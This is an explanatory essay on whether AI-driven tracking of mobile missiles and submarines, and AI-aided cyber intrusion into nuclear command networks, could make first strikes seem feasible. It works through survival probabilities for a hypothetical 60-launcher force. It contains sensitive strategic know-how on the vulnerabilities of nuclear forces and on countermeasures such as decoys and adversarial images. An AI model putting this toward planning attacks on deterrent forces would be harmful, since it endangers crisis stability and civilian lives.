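# When AI capability is read as preparation for a nuclear first strike

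## Why a weapon that is never used can still cause a crisis

Nuclear deterrence, the use of retaliatory threats to dissuade another state from attacking, works only while each side expects enough of its own weapons to survive an attack. Most nuclear powers protect their weapons by hiding them in submarines or on mobile launchers, vehicles that carry and fire ballistic missiles and survive by moving. Artificial intelligence could make these weapons easier to find, because the search largely means sorting through images, signals and records of past movements, which AI systems do quickly. A rival may conclude that such a system has made an attack on its nuclear forces possible, and act on that belief, even if the government fielding the system has no wish to attack anyone.

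### The basic terms

A first strike is an attack, nuclear or conventional, that aims to destroy most of a rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them. An example would be a peacetime missile salvo against every bomber airfield, submarine port and missile silo in a country. Strategists use the term counterforce for targeting an enemy's nuclear weapons and their command systems rather than its cities. AI entered counterforce planning early. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018), a paper from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, describes a US project of the late 1980s called the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment. Its designers wanted rule-based AI programs to turn reconnaissance data into plans for B-2 bombers to attack Soviet mobile launchers.

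Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with devastating force after absorbing a first strike. To deter an attack, Wohlstetter wrote in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), "means being able to strike back in spite of it". He showed that the number of weapons a country has is a poor measure of this ability, using an example from the journalist Richard Rovere. Rovere had supposed that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter even an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter estimated that each bomber would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving, even if the ten were kept at separate sites in the strongest shelters imaginable.

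He also listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force. It has to operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents, survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the air defences, and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation. An opponent who can stop the force at any one of these hurdles doesn't need to stop it at the others. Tracking software affects whether the force survives, but other uses of AI could affect other hurdles, such as getting the decision to retaliate from a leader to a launch crew.

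Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by attacking first or fears that the other would. It would be missing if two air forces parked all their nuclear bombers in the open, within reach of each other. Whoever attacked first would win, and both governments would know this and know that the other knew it. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) studied how a small initial chance of attack might grow in such a setting through a "multiplier" effect, as each side adds the other's fear of it to its own fear. He asked whether this could happen between two rational players who fully understood their predicament.

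Launch on warning means firing nuclear weapons when sensors report an incoming attack, before it lands. It saves missiles that would otherwise be destroyed in their silos, but it also means a false alarm could start a war. Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) gives the standard example of a warning system that may mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or a seagull for an attacking plane. For the same money, a rule that guards better against one mistake usually guards worse against the other. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system malfunctioned and reported an American attack that wasn't happening. Geist and Lohn think AI could improve stability by making such warnings more reliable, but they add that a government confident it can predict escalation might take risks it would otherwise avoid.

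### Capability, belief and intention

Suppose State A fields an AI system that combines satellite images, drone video and intercepted radio signals to track State B's 60 mobile launchers. Three questions are easy to confuse: how many launchers the system can track well enough for a weapon to hit them, how many State B's planners believe it can, and what State A wants the system for.

The answers can differ widely. Suppose the system loses track of most launchers soon after they leave their garages, and State A bought it only to detect whether State B had begun to disperse its missiles. State B's planners can't inspect the software or verify the motive, so their decision about the 60 launchers depends on their own estimate of both.

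Intention is the hardest of the three to convey, because the equipment looks much the same whatever its purpose. Geist and Lohn point out that both Cold War superpowers wanted forces for a pre-emptive attack, launched when the other side seemed about to strike. Such forces are difficult to tell apart from forces built for an unprovoked surprise attack, and officials in both capitals came to fear that the other was preparing one. Weapons meant for retaliation can also be misread. In November 2015 Russian television showed a briefing slide of Status-6, a nuclear-powered undersea drone that would carry an enormous warhead and rely on AI to evade defences on its own. Geist and Lohn judge that Russia probably conceived it as a last resort for striking back after an American first strike, but Western observers saw it as a doomsday machine.

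Estimates of capability can be too low or too high, and Wohlstetter gave an example of each. In 1956 the physicist P. M. S. Blackett, a Nobel laureate with wartime experience of military research, thought it unlikely that a hydrogen bomb could fit on an intercontinental missile. He didn't know that it could, because the fact was secret, and much of his optimism about the nuclear balance depended on this mistake. Wohlstetter's colleagues also reviewed early claims for various missiles and aircraft and found large errors, nearly all of them too optimistic. The estimated cost of one missile rose from about $35,000 in 1949 to some $2 million in 1957. A rival who believed what the makers of new weapons claimed would therefore often overrate the weapons.

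If State B's planners overrate the tracking system, they waste money and raise tensions, but if they underrate it, they may lose the country's deterrent. This gives them a reason for worst-case interpretation, which means planning as if a rival's system works as well as it possibly could and its owner will use it for attack. The habit is prudent from State B's perspective, but it means that State A's good intentions and the actual faults of its software may have very little effect on State B's planning.

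### The argument of 2018

Geist and Lohn argued in 2018 that a tracking and targeting system "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing". They made this argument while accepting that there are technical reasons to think even advanced AI would struggle to keep track of launchers, since data are scarce and a launcher can drive away while a weapon is in flight.

State B can come under pressure to act if it merely doubts that enough of its launchers would survive an attack. In peacetime it can respond by building more missiles, which is expensive and encourages State A to do the same. In a crisis it has no time to build more, so the pressure is to fire the missiles it has before they are destroyed. That pressure is greater if State A could attack with conventional weapons, because a conventional threat is far easier to believe than a nuclear one. Geist and Lohn see several ways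 for such a crisis to turn nuclear. State B might fire before it loses its weapons, retaliate after a failed disarming attack, or launch by accident in the confusion.

State A has a motive to leave State B's fear in place. If State B believes it could lose its deterrent, it may give way in a dispute before anyone makes an explicit threat. Geist and Lohn give this as one reason governments want counterforce capabilities despite the danger. This advantage also makes reassurance harder, since a government that says its system is harmless gives up some of it.

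They also suggest that a capability that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that already does. If the tracking system plainly fails, State B can ignore it. If it plainly works, and State B learns this in peacetime, State B knows that mobile launchers no longer protect it and can spend its money on something else. If the system half works, State B still has a force worth saving and good reason to think it may lose it, and neither government can predict how an attack would turn out. Participants in RAND's workshops on the subject agreed that the riskiest period comes just after AI first makes a new capability possible, when errors and misunderstandings are most likely.

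This second claim has weaker support. Geist and Lohn offer it as a possibility and do not compare the two cases formally. It also depends on State B having years to adapt. If State B discovered in the middle of a crisis that the system worked perfectly, it would not have that time, and the perfect system would surely be the more frightening one.

### Three workshops and three camps

RAND held the workshops in May and June 2017 to ask how AI might affect nuclear security by 2040. On 1 May, in Santa Monica, 16 participants, many of them RAND researchers, worked from four political scenarios. In one, Russia gained a clear lead in strategic weapons; in another, China drew level with the United States and Russia; in a third, Pakistan used tactical nuclear weapons to make an invading Indian force withdraw; in the fourth, a collapsing North Korean regime lashed out at its neighbours. The participants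 worked out what forces each side would have and looked for uses of AI that the states involved would want. They seemed to agree that advanced AI would probably make a future standoff less stable, though they also supposed that every destabilising technology has a stabilising counter.

On 25 May in San Francisco, 19 people discussed the tracking problem: seven from AI, five from national security, three from both and four from neither. One subgroup, made up mostly of nuclear specialists, concluded that AI could find and target a rival's retaliatory forces. Another subgroup, which included a prominent expert on generative adversarial networks, disagreed. In these networks, one neural network learns to make fakes that deceive a second. This subgroup thought that most learning systems are inherently open to deception, so a state could use the same methods to hide its launchers. The split is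 suggestive, though the groups were small, because the people most ready to believe the system would work came mostly from the profession that would have to plan against it.

On 9 June, 15 participants in Arlington, Virginia, including officials from the Army, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the State Department, considered how to defeat such a system. They proposed attacking its sensors and communications rather than the AI.

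Geist and Lohn sorted the opinions they heard into three camps. Complacents think the technical problem is too hard, because there is not enough data and AI will still be unable to tell a launcher from a decoy in 2040. Alarmists expect AI to expose existing forces or upset the balance in some other way, and some of them would keep algorithms out of nuclear decisions altogether. They are also the ones who argue that an adversary who merely believes the tracking system works will feel pressure to attack pre-emptively or build a larger arsenal. Subversionists focus on how easily an opponent can trick, hack or mislead an AI system, which they think can make the balance either more or less stable. State B regains confidence in its launchers if it trusts its ability to fool the tracker, which steadies the balance, but a first strike starts to look feasible to an attacker who expects to fool the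 other side's warning system.

Complacents and Alarmists disagree less than their names imply, and both may be right about the same system. Complacents make claims about what the system can do, while Alarmists are largely concerned with what a rival will believe. The Complacents' argument would calm a crisis only if State B's planners knew the system's engineering limits and trusted that they were real. The dispute therefore depends on whether outsiders can see the limits of a secret system, which nobody at the workshops could settle.

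The workshops provide only informed opinion as evidence. Geist and Lohn warn that their participants were probably more interested in AI safety than the typical AI engineer, so Complacents may be more common than the discussions suggested. They also mention no Russian or Chinese participants, so their account of what a rival would fear rests mostly on American expectations.

### Military AI in 2026

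In 2018, Geist and Lohn called the image recognition and sensor integration needed to track launchers forbiddingly difficult. AI is now routine in intelligence analysis and planning, at least in the United States. The main American system is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which merges data streams for commanders and speeds up targeting. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude model through Maven to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. They say this was more than double the tempo at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Pentagon's chief AI officer credits Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that the number of users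 rose from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 by September.

The US military is adopting AI widely and fast. Constantin's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (2026) reported in June that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general-purpose AI platform, had grown from 80,000 users at its December launch to 1.5 million a day. Kane and Chaudhry describe a rule that the department adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release, and a June 2026 presidential memorandum that presses for speed. Tucker's *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026) describes a newer tool meant to give commanders fresh target options in that time. Analysts also use AI. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) relays a CNN report that US forces prepared to intercept a Chinese vessel after an analyst's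 chatbot misidentified its cargo as parts for nuclear weapons. US adversaries use AI too. CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* reported, from Anthropic's own disclosure, that an Iran-linked adversary used Claude to try to target US naval forces.

Nuclear uses of AI lag well behind. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, wrote in June that AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Some work continues, for instance on the cybersecurity of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, networks and procedures that warn of attack and carry launch orders. The United States is modernising NC3, whose early-warning part is already semi-automated. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, treats how to bring AI into the system as an open question.

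This ordering of priorities would give a rival only limited comfort. The software that could threaten State B's 60 launchers is intelligence software joined to conventional weapons, the area where adoption has been fastest. The figures from Iran cover users and targets struck, but not how many hidden, moving launchers the system found or how long it could follow them. A foreign planner must guess, with little evidence beyond public statements from officials who are proud of the system, one of whom called the result "magic on the battlefield".

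Both the government about to deploy such a system and the rival watching it need to judge the system well. The deploying government knows its own purpose and can test the software, so it easily forgets that its rival doesn't know the purpose or how well the software works. It has to estimate what its rival believes before a crisis reveals it. The rival must decide from fragmentary evidence whether its deterrent is at risk. It can err by missing a real threat or by putting its forces on alert against software that cannot find a mobile missile launcher in a forest.

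## Estimating how many missiles and submarines would survive

An estimate of how threatening an AI system looks to a rival starts with the weapons the rival would have left after an attack. States protect these weapons through hardening, concealment and redundancy (Lieber and Press, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, 2017). Hardening includes putting missiles in reinforced silos, and redundancy means having many weapons of several kinds. AI mostly affects concealment, so it matters most for mobile launchers and submarines, which depend on it. It adds less to an attack on silos, because both sides know where they are. In missile defence, AI affects only what the surviving weapons can do.

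### Mobile launchers

To destroy a hidden launcher, an attacker must record it with a sensor, pick it out of the data, pass its position to a weapon, and get the weapon there before the launcher drives off. If each of these four steps succeeds nine times in ten, the whole sequence succeeds about two times in three, and about 21 of State B's 60 launchers survive. AI can greatly improve the second step and speed up the third.

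The American Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment (SAPE) of the late 1980s was an early attempt at this. Geist and Lohn describe SAPE as part of a planned family of systems that together could have seriously endangered the Soviet arsenal, though SAPE itself would not have controlled any nuclear weapon directly. However, the AI of the time rarely worked well outside laboratory demonstrations.

Today's software is far better suited to the task. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed the problem in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation. Winter-Levy thinks the United States probably already collects more satellite, aircraft and radio data than its analysts can read. It also has plenty of pictures of the vehicles, since China parades them through Beijing. Programs trained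 on this material could shrink the area an attacker has to search, perhaps by orders of magnitude. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, adds that drones could watch launchers continuously while algorithms combine data from different sensors.

But software can't find a launcher that no sensor has recorded. Camera satellites need daylight and fairly clear skies. In *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, Fetter and Sankaran (2024) estimate that both conditions hold over land for about 30% of the hours in a year. They checked the 2021 weather records for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, and found that cameras overhead could have seen all four at once in only 64 of the year's 8,760 hours.

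Continuous tracking depends on radar, which works at night and through cloud. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office studied a network of 21 radar satellites that would have cost $33–46 billion to develop and build and about as much again to operate for 20 years. According to Fetter and Sankaran, the network could have produced sharp images of a given area only 20–40% of the time. In the MIT doctoral thesis *Hide and Seek* (2021), MacDonald simulated networks for following mobile launchers and found that they would need 50 or more satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars.

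Those prices may not hold. Fetter and Sankaran describe radar satellites from the Finnish company ICEYE that weigh 85 kilograms and cost $5–10 million each. Each surveys roughly a hundredth of the area that a satellite in the 2007 study would have covered, so about 2,100 of them would match that study's 21 satellites, for some $10–20 billion before launch and operating costs. The comparison is crude, but it suggests that expense protects State B less than it did in 2007. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues more generally that cost has done more than physics to prevent disarming strikes, so a large lead in AI could make them feasible.

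Delay is harder for an attacker to overcome. A launcher keeps moving during a weapon's flight and, as Horowitz points out, while the launcher's position is being sent to the weapon. RAND modelling reported by Geist and Lohn found that even with perfect knowledge of the starting position, an attacker would need three to five submarine-launched nuclear warheads, arriving after ten minutes, to cover everywhere one launcher might have gone. For 60 launchers, that means 180 to 300 warheads. One or two cruise missiles per launcher could be enough if fired from nearby, and conventional weapons might be enough from very close range. State B's planners should therefore watch where State A bases its missiles as closely as its software.

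State B can also make the launchers harder to recognise. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on an intercontinental missile carried in a vehicle that looked identical from the outside to an ordinary articulated lorry. Fetter and Sankaran think that even the sharpest satellite pictures could not have distinguished these vehicles from the hundreds of thousands of lorries on Soviet roads. Suppose State B hid its 60 launchers this way among 200,000 similar lorries, and State A's software recognised every launcher but wrongly flagged one lorry in a thousand. State A would then have 260 vehicles to attack, 200 of them ordinary lorries.

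Other countermeasures are even cheaper. Lalwani mentions netting over roads and dummy vehicles, and Winter-Levy adds that State B could drive its launchers faster. Against radio interception, Fetter and Sankaran suggest that a state could use generative AI to produce false transmissions and deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one. MacDonald found that low-cost measures, some already available, would defeat radar tracking. In a later talk, *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, he extended this conclusion to several kinds of sensor used together.

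Image-recognition networks can misclassify a picture after changes too small for a person to notice. These altered images often fool other networks, including ones whose workings the attacker has never seen, so State B could develop such images using a substitute network. Fetter and Sankaran cite a 2020 paper showing how to break 13 proposed defences, though it offers no single attack that works against every defence.

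Programs can also fail without anyone trying to fool them. The US Air Force trained an experimental target recogniser on images of a single missile seen at a slant, then tested it in 2021 on several missiles seen from almost directly above. It was right about 25% of the time while reporting 90% confidence. Recognition software is certainly better in 2026, but it may still face disguises that State B has kept hidden until a war. In the 1991 Gulf War, incoming Iraqi missiles broke up in flight and confused the American Patriot defence system, which needed eleven software changes before it worked properly. An attacker trying to disarm a nuclear power would have no time to make such changes.

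These protections work only if the launchers are out on the roads. In peacetime, many may sit in garages at known locations, and Fetter and Sankaran worry that an attacker who saw crews preparing to leave would feel pressure to strike before they left. If 40 of State B's 60 launchers are in garages, a peacetime estimate should begin with the other 20.

### Submarines

Missile submarines are harder to find than launchers because the sea blocks most of the signals that work on land. Radar barely penetrates water, so navies listen instead, but Winter-Levy notes that submarines are getting quieter while commercial shipping makes the oceans noisier. An optimist about AI would expect it to find submarines by combining faint sounds with the small disturbances steel hulls cause in the Earth's magnetic field and satellite radar images of wakes. The US Office of Naval Research has tried part of this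 through Task Force Ocean, which Horowitz describes as setting out to build large ocean datasets and use reinforcement learning (training a program by trial and reward) to outperform people at tracking.

Wakes are of little help in finding submarines. Fetter and Sankaran report that a shallow, fast submarine raises surface waves of 10 to 20 centimetres. A radar satellite might detect these, but only in a mode that examines a small patch of sea, so the searcher would already have to know where to look. At a depth of 100 metres and a speed of five knots, a submarine leaves no detectable waves.

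Underwater drones have other limits. They have to be quiet and stay at sea for long periods, but a small vehicle carries little power, and messages travel badly through water. Horowitz thinks that watching even the British and Chinese fleets, which have to pass through known narrow waters, would take so many sensors that it would require better batteries and smaller electronics as well as AI. The most recent detailed study, Sanchez's *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (2026), examined quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI. It found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without sending out a pulse, improved detection, and the gain was modest. Sanchez judges a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

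Some navies have hidden their submarines less successfully than others. Lieber and Press say that during parts of the Cold War the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. Winter-Levy attributes this to noisy Soviet boats and to geography, since they had to leave through passages such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. American submarines had open ocean off both coasts. An estimate of how many submarines would survive therefore has to be made for a particular fleet and the waters it uses.

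China is now building its own sensors. In *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, Graham and Singer describe a planned five-layer network, from the seabed to space, that challenges American and allied submarines in the western Pacific. Winter-Levy points out that such a network can also protect its owner's submarines near home. Shanahan, a retired American general, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that an adversary's AI could erode confidence in retaliation if it could reliably locate submerged missile submarines. Sanchez's findings indicate that this is hard to do, but a government that sees the network growing may act before its submarines can be reliably located.

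### Silos and missile defence

Silos became vulnerable because missiles became more accurate, and AI contributed little to that. Lieber and Press calculate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance in 2017. At the 2017 rate, firing one warhead at each of 200 silos would leave about 20 intact, and firing two at each would leave about two, assuming the warheads fail independently. AI might improve a weapon's final guidance, but most of the threat to silos already exists without it. A state that relies on silos can protect its missiles mainly by launching them on warning of an attack, so the estimate has to include its warning sensors and command networks.

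Missile defence would be used after the attack, against the missiles that survived it. A defender must track warheads moving at some 20 times the speed of sound and hit them within about half an hour of launch. Winter-Levy expects AI to help predict their paths and tell real warheads from decoys, and perhaps to help design lighter interceptors. But the AI's training data would come largely from a rival's missile tests, which the rival can stage to mislead. Decoys also tend to cost less than interceptors. He cites American discussion of spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

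Even a mediocre missile defence matters more after a first strike has reduced the retaliating force. Suppose State B has 60 launchers, each with one single-warhead missile. If State A destroys each launcher with a probability of 0.90 and then shoots down half the missiles that the survivors fire, each of State B's weapons has a 5% chance of surviving the strike and getting through (0.10 × 0.50). The chance would be the same if State A had no defence but destroyed 95% of the launchers.

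### The arithmetic for 60 launchers

The probabilities in the example cover the whole sequence, from seeing a launcher to destroying it. If State A destroys each of the 60 launchers with probability *p*, the expected number of survivors is 60 × (1 − *p*). If each launcher's survival is independent of the others', the chance that none survives is *p*⁶⁰.

| Case | Expected survivors | Chance that none survives |
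|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.90 | 6 | 0.2% |
| *p* = 0.95 | 3 | 4.6% |
| *p* = 0.99 | 0.6 | 55% |
| *p* = 0.90, plus a 10% chance of a breakthrough that exposes every launcher | 5.4 | 10% |

In the first three rows, the chance of total loss stays small until the attack is almost perfect, then rises steeply. For a 90% chance of destroying every launcher, State A would need about a 0.998 probability of destroying each one. By contrast, if State A could destroy each of four submarines with a probability of 0.90, there would be about a 66% chance that none survived. A small fleet is safe only because each boat is so hard to find, and its numbers would give it little protection if that changed.

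The fourth row drops the assumption that each launcher's survival is independent of the others'. That assumption was always doubtful because the same satellites, software and weather affect the search for all 60. Suppose there is a 10% chance that State A has made an AI breakthrough that lets it locate and destroy every launcher at once, and a 90% chance that the first row's figures still apply. The expected number of survivors falls only from 6 to 5.4 (0.9 × 6), but the chance that none survives rises from 0.18% to about 10% (0.10 + 0.9 × 0.0018), an increase of more than 50 times.

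Shared causes can also ruin an attack. If the 0.99 case includes a 10% chance that State B has a disguise that completely defeats the tracker, the expected number of survivors rises from 0.6 to about 6.5, and the chance that none survives falls from 55% to 49%. Judged only by the expected number of survivors, this attack looks slightly worse than the one in the first row, although it is far more likely to destroy the whole force.

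### Two cautious planners

State A's cautious planner has to tell a president what could go wrong. In the fourth row, there is still a 90% chance that at least one launcher survives and fires, and most likely several would. The planner also has reason to distrust the 10% chance that none does. Nobody can rehearse an attack on all of a rival's nuclear forces, so the first real test of the breakthrough would come on the day of the war. If the tracker, like the Air Force's recogniser, had a claimed success rate of 90% but a true rate of 25%, State A would expect to face 45 launchers instead of six. A cautious planner would therefore assume that the decoys work and advise against attacking.

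State B's planner has to make sure that State B can retaliate. The chance of losing the entire force has risen from one in 550 to one in ten, and the loss could not be repaired afterwards. A prudent planner in this position would therefore assume that the breakthrough has happened and the decoys don't work. The two planners could agree on every figure in the table and still reach opposite conclusions, because each is guarding against a different disaster.

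State A's government can therefore be sincere when it says that it would never attack on such odds, but State B's planners maintain a deterrent because they can't rely on a rival's caution. How State B responds to its fear of an attack, including whether it puts its forces on higher alert, depends on more than these numbers.

### How many survivors are enough

For a long time, China had poor odds of being able to retaliate after a nuclear first strike. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) used a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to estimate how China's forces would have fared against the Soviet Union in 1984 and the United States in 2000 and 2010. He found that China's ability to retaliate "has been and remains far from assured", and he infers that China sets a very low standard for effective deterrence. In an earlier article, *Certainty of Uncertainty*, he called the approach "first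 strike uncertainty", meaning that China relied on keeping any attacker from being confident of complete success. In terms of the example, China relied on State A's planner being cautious.

Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, also concluded that China's DF-31 missiles were not guaranteed to survive an attack from an arsenal as large as the American one, though he doubted that a proposed American radar network could track them continuously. If a nuclear power can accept such odds for decades, a modest improvement in State A's software shouldn't by itself cause panic. As Wu acknowledges, this argument holds only if the attacker's uncertainty is high enough to deter an attack. His cases end in 2010, before the current generation of AI, and large numbers of cheap radar satellites might reduce the uncertainty on which China relied.

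Lieber and Press think nuclear forces are getting harder to hide. American forces had great trouble finding mobile Iraqi missiles in 1991, and since then they have gained better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, as well as faster data processing. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, the article on which their brief is based, they conclude that the United States should improve its counterforce capabilities and avoid cutting its own arsenal. They are persuasive on silos, where the effect of accuracy has been measured. Their evidence on concealment is weaker. They show that the tools for finding weapons have improved, but so have the tools for hiding them.

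Bracken (2026) goes further in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, writing that AI, combined with hacked phones, computer vision, space sensors and drones, can now track and destroy mobile targets, including submarines and many missiles. His main example is a car insurer's app, which tracks a driver's speed, braking and habits closely enough to tell a parent from a teenager. The example shows how much a program can learn from data about routine behaviour, but drivers install the app in return for a discount, while a missile crew can leave its phones behind and change its routine. Bracken also says that no technological advantage lasts long, which would apply to a tracking system too.

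Horowitz is more doubtful that AI will expose launchers or submarines, because of the problems with delay, power and communication already described. He accepts that the danger grows if AI, batteries, communications and strike weapons all improve faster than most experts expect. AI has since advanced very quickly, but satellites, batteries and missiles take longer to build, so his objections have held up better than a forecast about software alone would have.

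Winter-Levy and Lalwani also think a fully disarming strike remains very unlikely, though they expect the fear of one to feed an arms race. Much then depends on whether an attacker gains anything by destroying 90% of an arsenal. Winter-Levy describes two schools. One, dominant among academics, holds that the attacker gains almost nothing, since the remaining 10% would still devastate it. The other, known as damage limitation and long part of American policy, sees a great difference between losing two cities and losing 20. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, a chapter published by Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, describes an optimistic view that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly. If State A's leaders belong to the first school, six surviving launchers keep State B safe. If they believe in damage limitation, State B has reason to worry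 well before the chance of losing its whole arsenal becomes large.

Stronger powers share this worry. *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific* (Wermeling, 2026) discusses doubts about whether mobile missile launchers in new American army and marine units could survive Chinese surveillance. The American military therefore has to think about how to hide its own forces while it develops tools to find an adversary's.

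Winter-Levy adds that vulnerability appears when a seeker's technology improves faster than the hider can adapt, which bears directly on the fourth row of the table. State B can see new satellites and seabed sensors and has time to respond, but it may never learn that State A has begun running a much better program on images it already collects. State B can partly limit its estimate of the threat by counting State A's radar satellites and the missiles based nearby, since software alone can't supply either. Within that limit, its planners have little evidence for estimating the chance of a breakthrough. If they put it at 1%, the risk of losing all 60 launchers is about 1.2%, and if they put it at 30%, the risk is about 30%.

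## Estimating the threat to nuclear command networks

State B's surviving launchers can retaliate only if someone gives the order and it reaches the crews. Suppose again that State A has a 90% chance of destroying each of the 60 launchers, which leaves a 0.2% chance that none survives. If there is also a 5% chance that the launch order never arrives, State B's chance of being unable to retaliate rises to about 5.2%. Doubling the number of launchers would reduce that only to 5.0%, so a state that worries about its command network can't solve the problem by building more missiles.

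### Warning, decision and transmission

NC3 has to warn of an attack, help leaders decide how to respond and carry their orders. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (Lindsay, 2019) describes the equipment for each job. Satellites and radars detect missile launches. Command systems collect these warnings and other intelligence for political leaders and commanders. Communication links take the order to crews on land, at sea and in the air, who must check that it is genuine before acting on it. If the warning fails, State B may lose missiles that it could have launched in time. If its leaders cannot decide, or their order does not reach the crews, the surviving missiles are not launched.

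The boundaries of such a network are hard to define. Shanahan points out that the US Air Force alone owns over 100 NC3 systems, and that many ordinary military sensors and networks feed, or could feed, into the nuclear system. Any estimate of the network's exposure has to include those sensors and networks too.

The network also has to meet two conflicting demands, which Lindsay calls the "always-never" criteria. The weapons must always be ready when a legitimate leader gives the order, and nobody must ever be able to use them by accident or without permission. If State B fears that an attack would cut off its leaders, it can let officers in the field launch on their own authority. This helps satisfy the "always" demand but weakens the safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use, and State B may do it even if nobody has interfered with its network.

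### Flaws that nobody can count

State B can't count the undiscovered flaws in its software the way it counts its launchers. Engineers who have found and fixed 200 flaws can't tell whether five remain or 500. The usual remedy is spare equipment, but the spares may have the same flaws. Suppose State B can send its order by three routes, each with a 10% chance of failing in a war. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.1%. If there is also a 5% chance that the routes share a flaw State A can exploit, that figure rises to about 5.1%, and a fourth route with the same software would hardly reduce it. Lindsay therefore recommends using different kinds of equipment as well as more of it, though mixed systems are harder to make work together.

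An AI system that is good at finding flaws makes this worse even if no one uses it against State B. If State A's models have found old weaknesses in widely used systems, State B's planners have to consider what the same models would find in their own. They should raise the 5% estimate, but they have no good way to decide how far, because they can't limit it by counting satellites and missiles as they could with the tracking system. Relatedly, Shanahan argues that the mere perception of a government putting AI into its own command system could be destabilising.

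Finding a flaw in a nuclear command system is not nearly enough to disable it. Lindsay thinks that an attacker would also need lengthy reconnaissance, expert knowledge of the particular system, rehearsals, and a good idea of how the people in the organisation would cope when their equipment failed. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli sabotage of Iran's uranium enrichment, took years of preparation, and he expects an operational nuclear force to be a harder target. AI has become much better at finding flaws since he wrote this in 2019, but it probably helps less with predicting how a foreign general will improvise. State A also could not rehearse the whole operation on the real network without risking discovery.

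### Why spying looks like preparation for attack

Access to a computer network gained for spying may also serve for sabotage, whereas a satellite that photographs a launcher can't destroy it. Stuxnet, for example, began as reconnaissance. Lindsay discusses this problem as the "cybersecurity dilemma". State A might enter State B's network only to confirm that State B has a working deterrent, which would normally be stabilizing. But if State B's engineers discover the intrusion, they can't tell whether the intruder has also left something destructive behind or could add it later.

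If State B discovers an intrusion in peacetime, it can repair the network and complain, though it will trust State A less in the next crisis. During a crisis, the same discovery may lead its leaders to conclude that a first strike has begun. AI could make such discoveries more common, since State B can use it to search its own network for intruders. Most of the intruders it finds may only be spying, but its leaders would have to judge each case without knowing that.

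Plans can alarm a rival as much as intrusions do. Lindsay describes Canopy Wing, an American Cold War programme that combined electronic warfare and information operations to weaken Soviet control of nuclear and conventional forces. Warsaw Pact officials learned of these preparations through espionage and said they "sent ice-cold shivers down our spines".

### An advantage that State A cannot reveal

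A state can show a rival its missiles without losing them, but if it reveals secret access to the rival's network, the rival can fix the vulnerability. Lindsay calls this the "cyber commitment problem". As a result, State A may know that State B's deterrent no longer works while State B continues to bargain as though it did.

Suppose the two states dispute something worth 100 points to each. State A believes that State B's launch orders will not get through. It expects to gain 90 points from a war and lose 10 fighting it, so it will not settle for less than 80. State B believes that its deterrent works and insists on at least 40. The demands add up to 120, so no settlement can satisfy both. If State B knew that State A had access to its network, it would expect to gain nothing from a war and might settle for 20. But State A can't tell State B about the access, because State B would then repair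 the network and go back to demanding 40.

These figures leave out the damage from nuclear retaliation. If State A put that damage at 1,000 points, it would accept the 60 points that State B is willing to concede unless it thought the chance of retaliation was below 2% (80 − 1,000 × 0.02 = 60). Secret access therefore has to look almost perfect before it gives a careful government a reason to fight. But State A could overestimate its access, which Lindsay lists as a separate danger. The access also may not last, since State B will change its systems once a war starts, and this gives State A a reason to act early.

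Lindsay lists 21 ways cyber operations could make nuclear escalation more likely, and he considers this one the most dangerous. Most of the others depend on confusion, panic or malfunction, and calm leaders would have a good chance of avoiding them, but in this one calm leaders on both sides could reason correctly from what they knew and still end up at war. He also stresses that all 21 are very unlikely, and that a successful disarming operation against well-protected command systems would be extremely hard.

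The danger also differs between pairs of rivals. Lindsay thinks it is greatest where a state with a small arsenal and weak cyber defences faces a stronger nuclear power that is good at cyber attack, such as North Korea facing the United States. He rates the risk among the United States, Russia and China as moderate, because each can retaliate or has competent defences, or both. State B has only 60 launchers, so it should assume its risk is closer to North Korea's unless its network is unusually well defended.

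### How the shape of a network affects the danger

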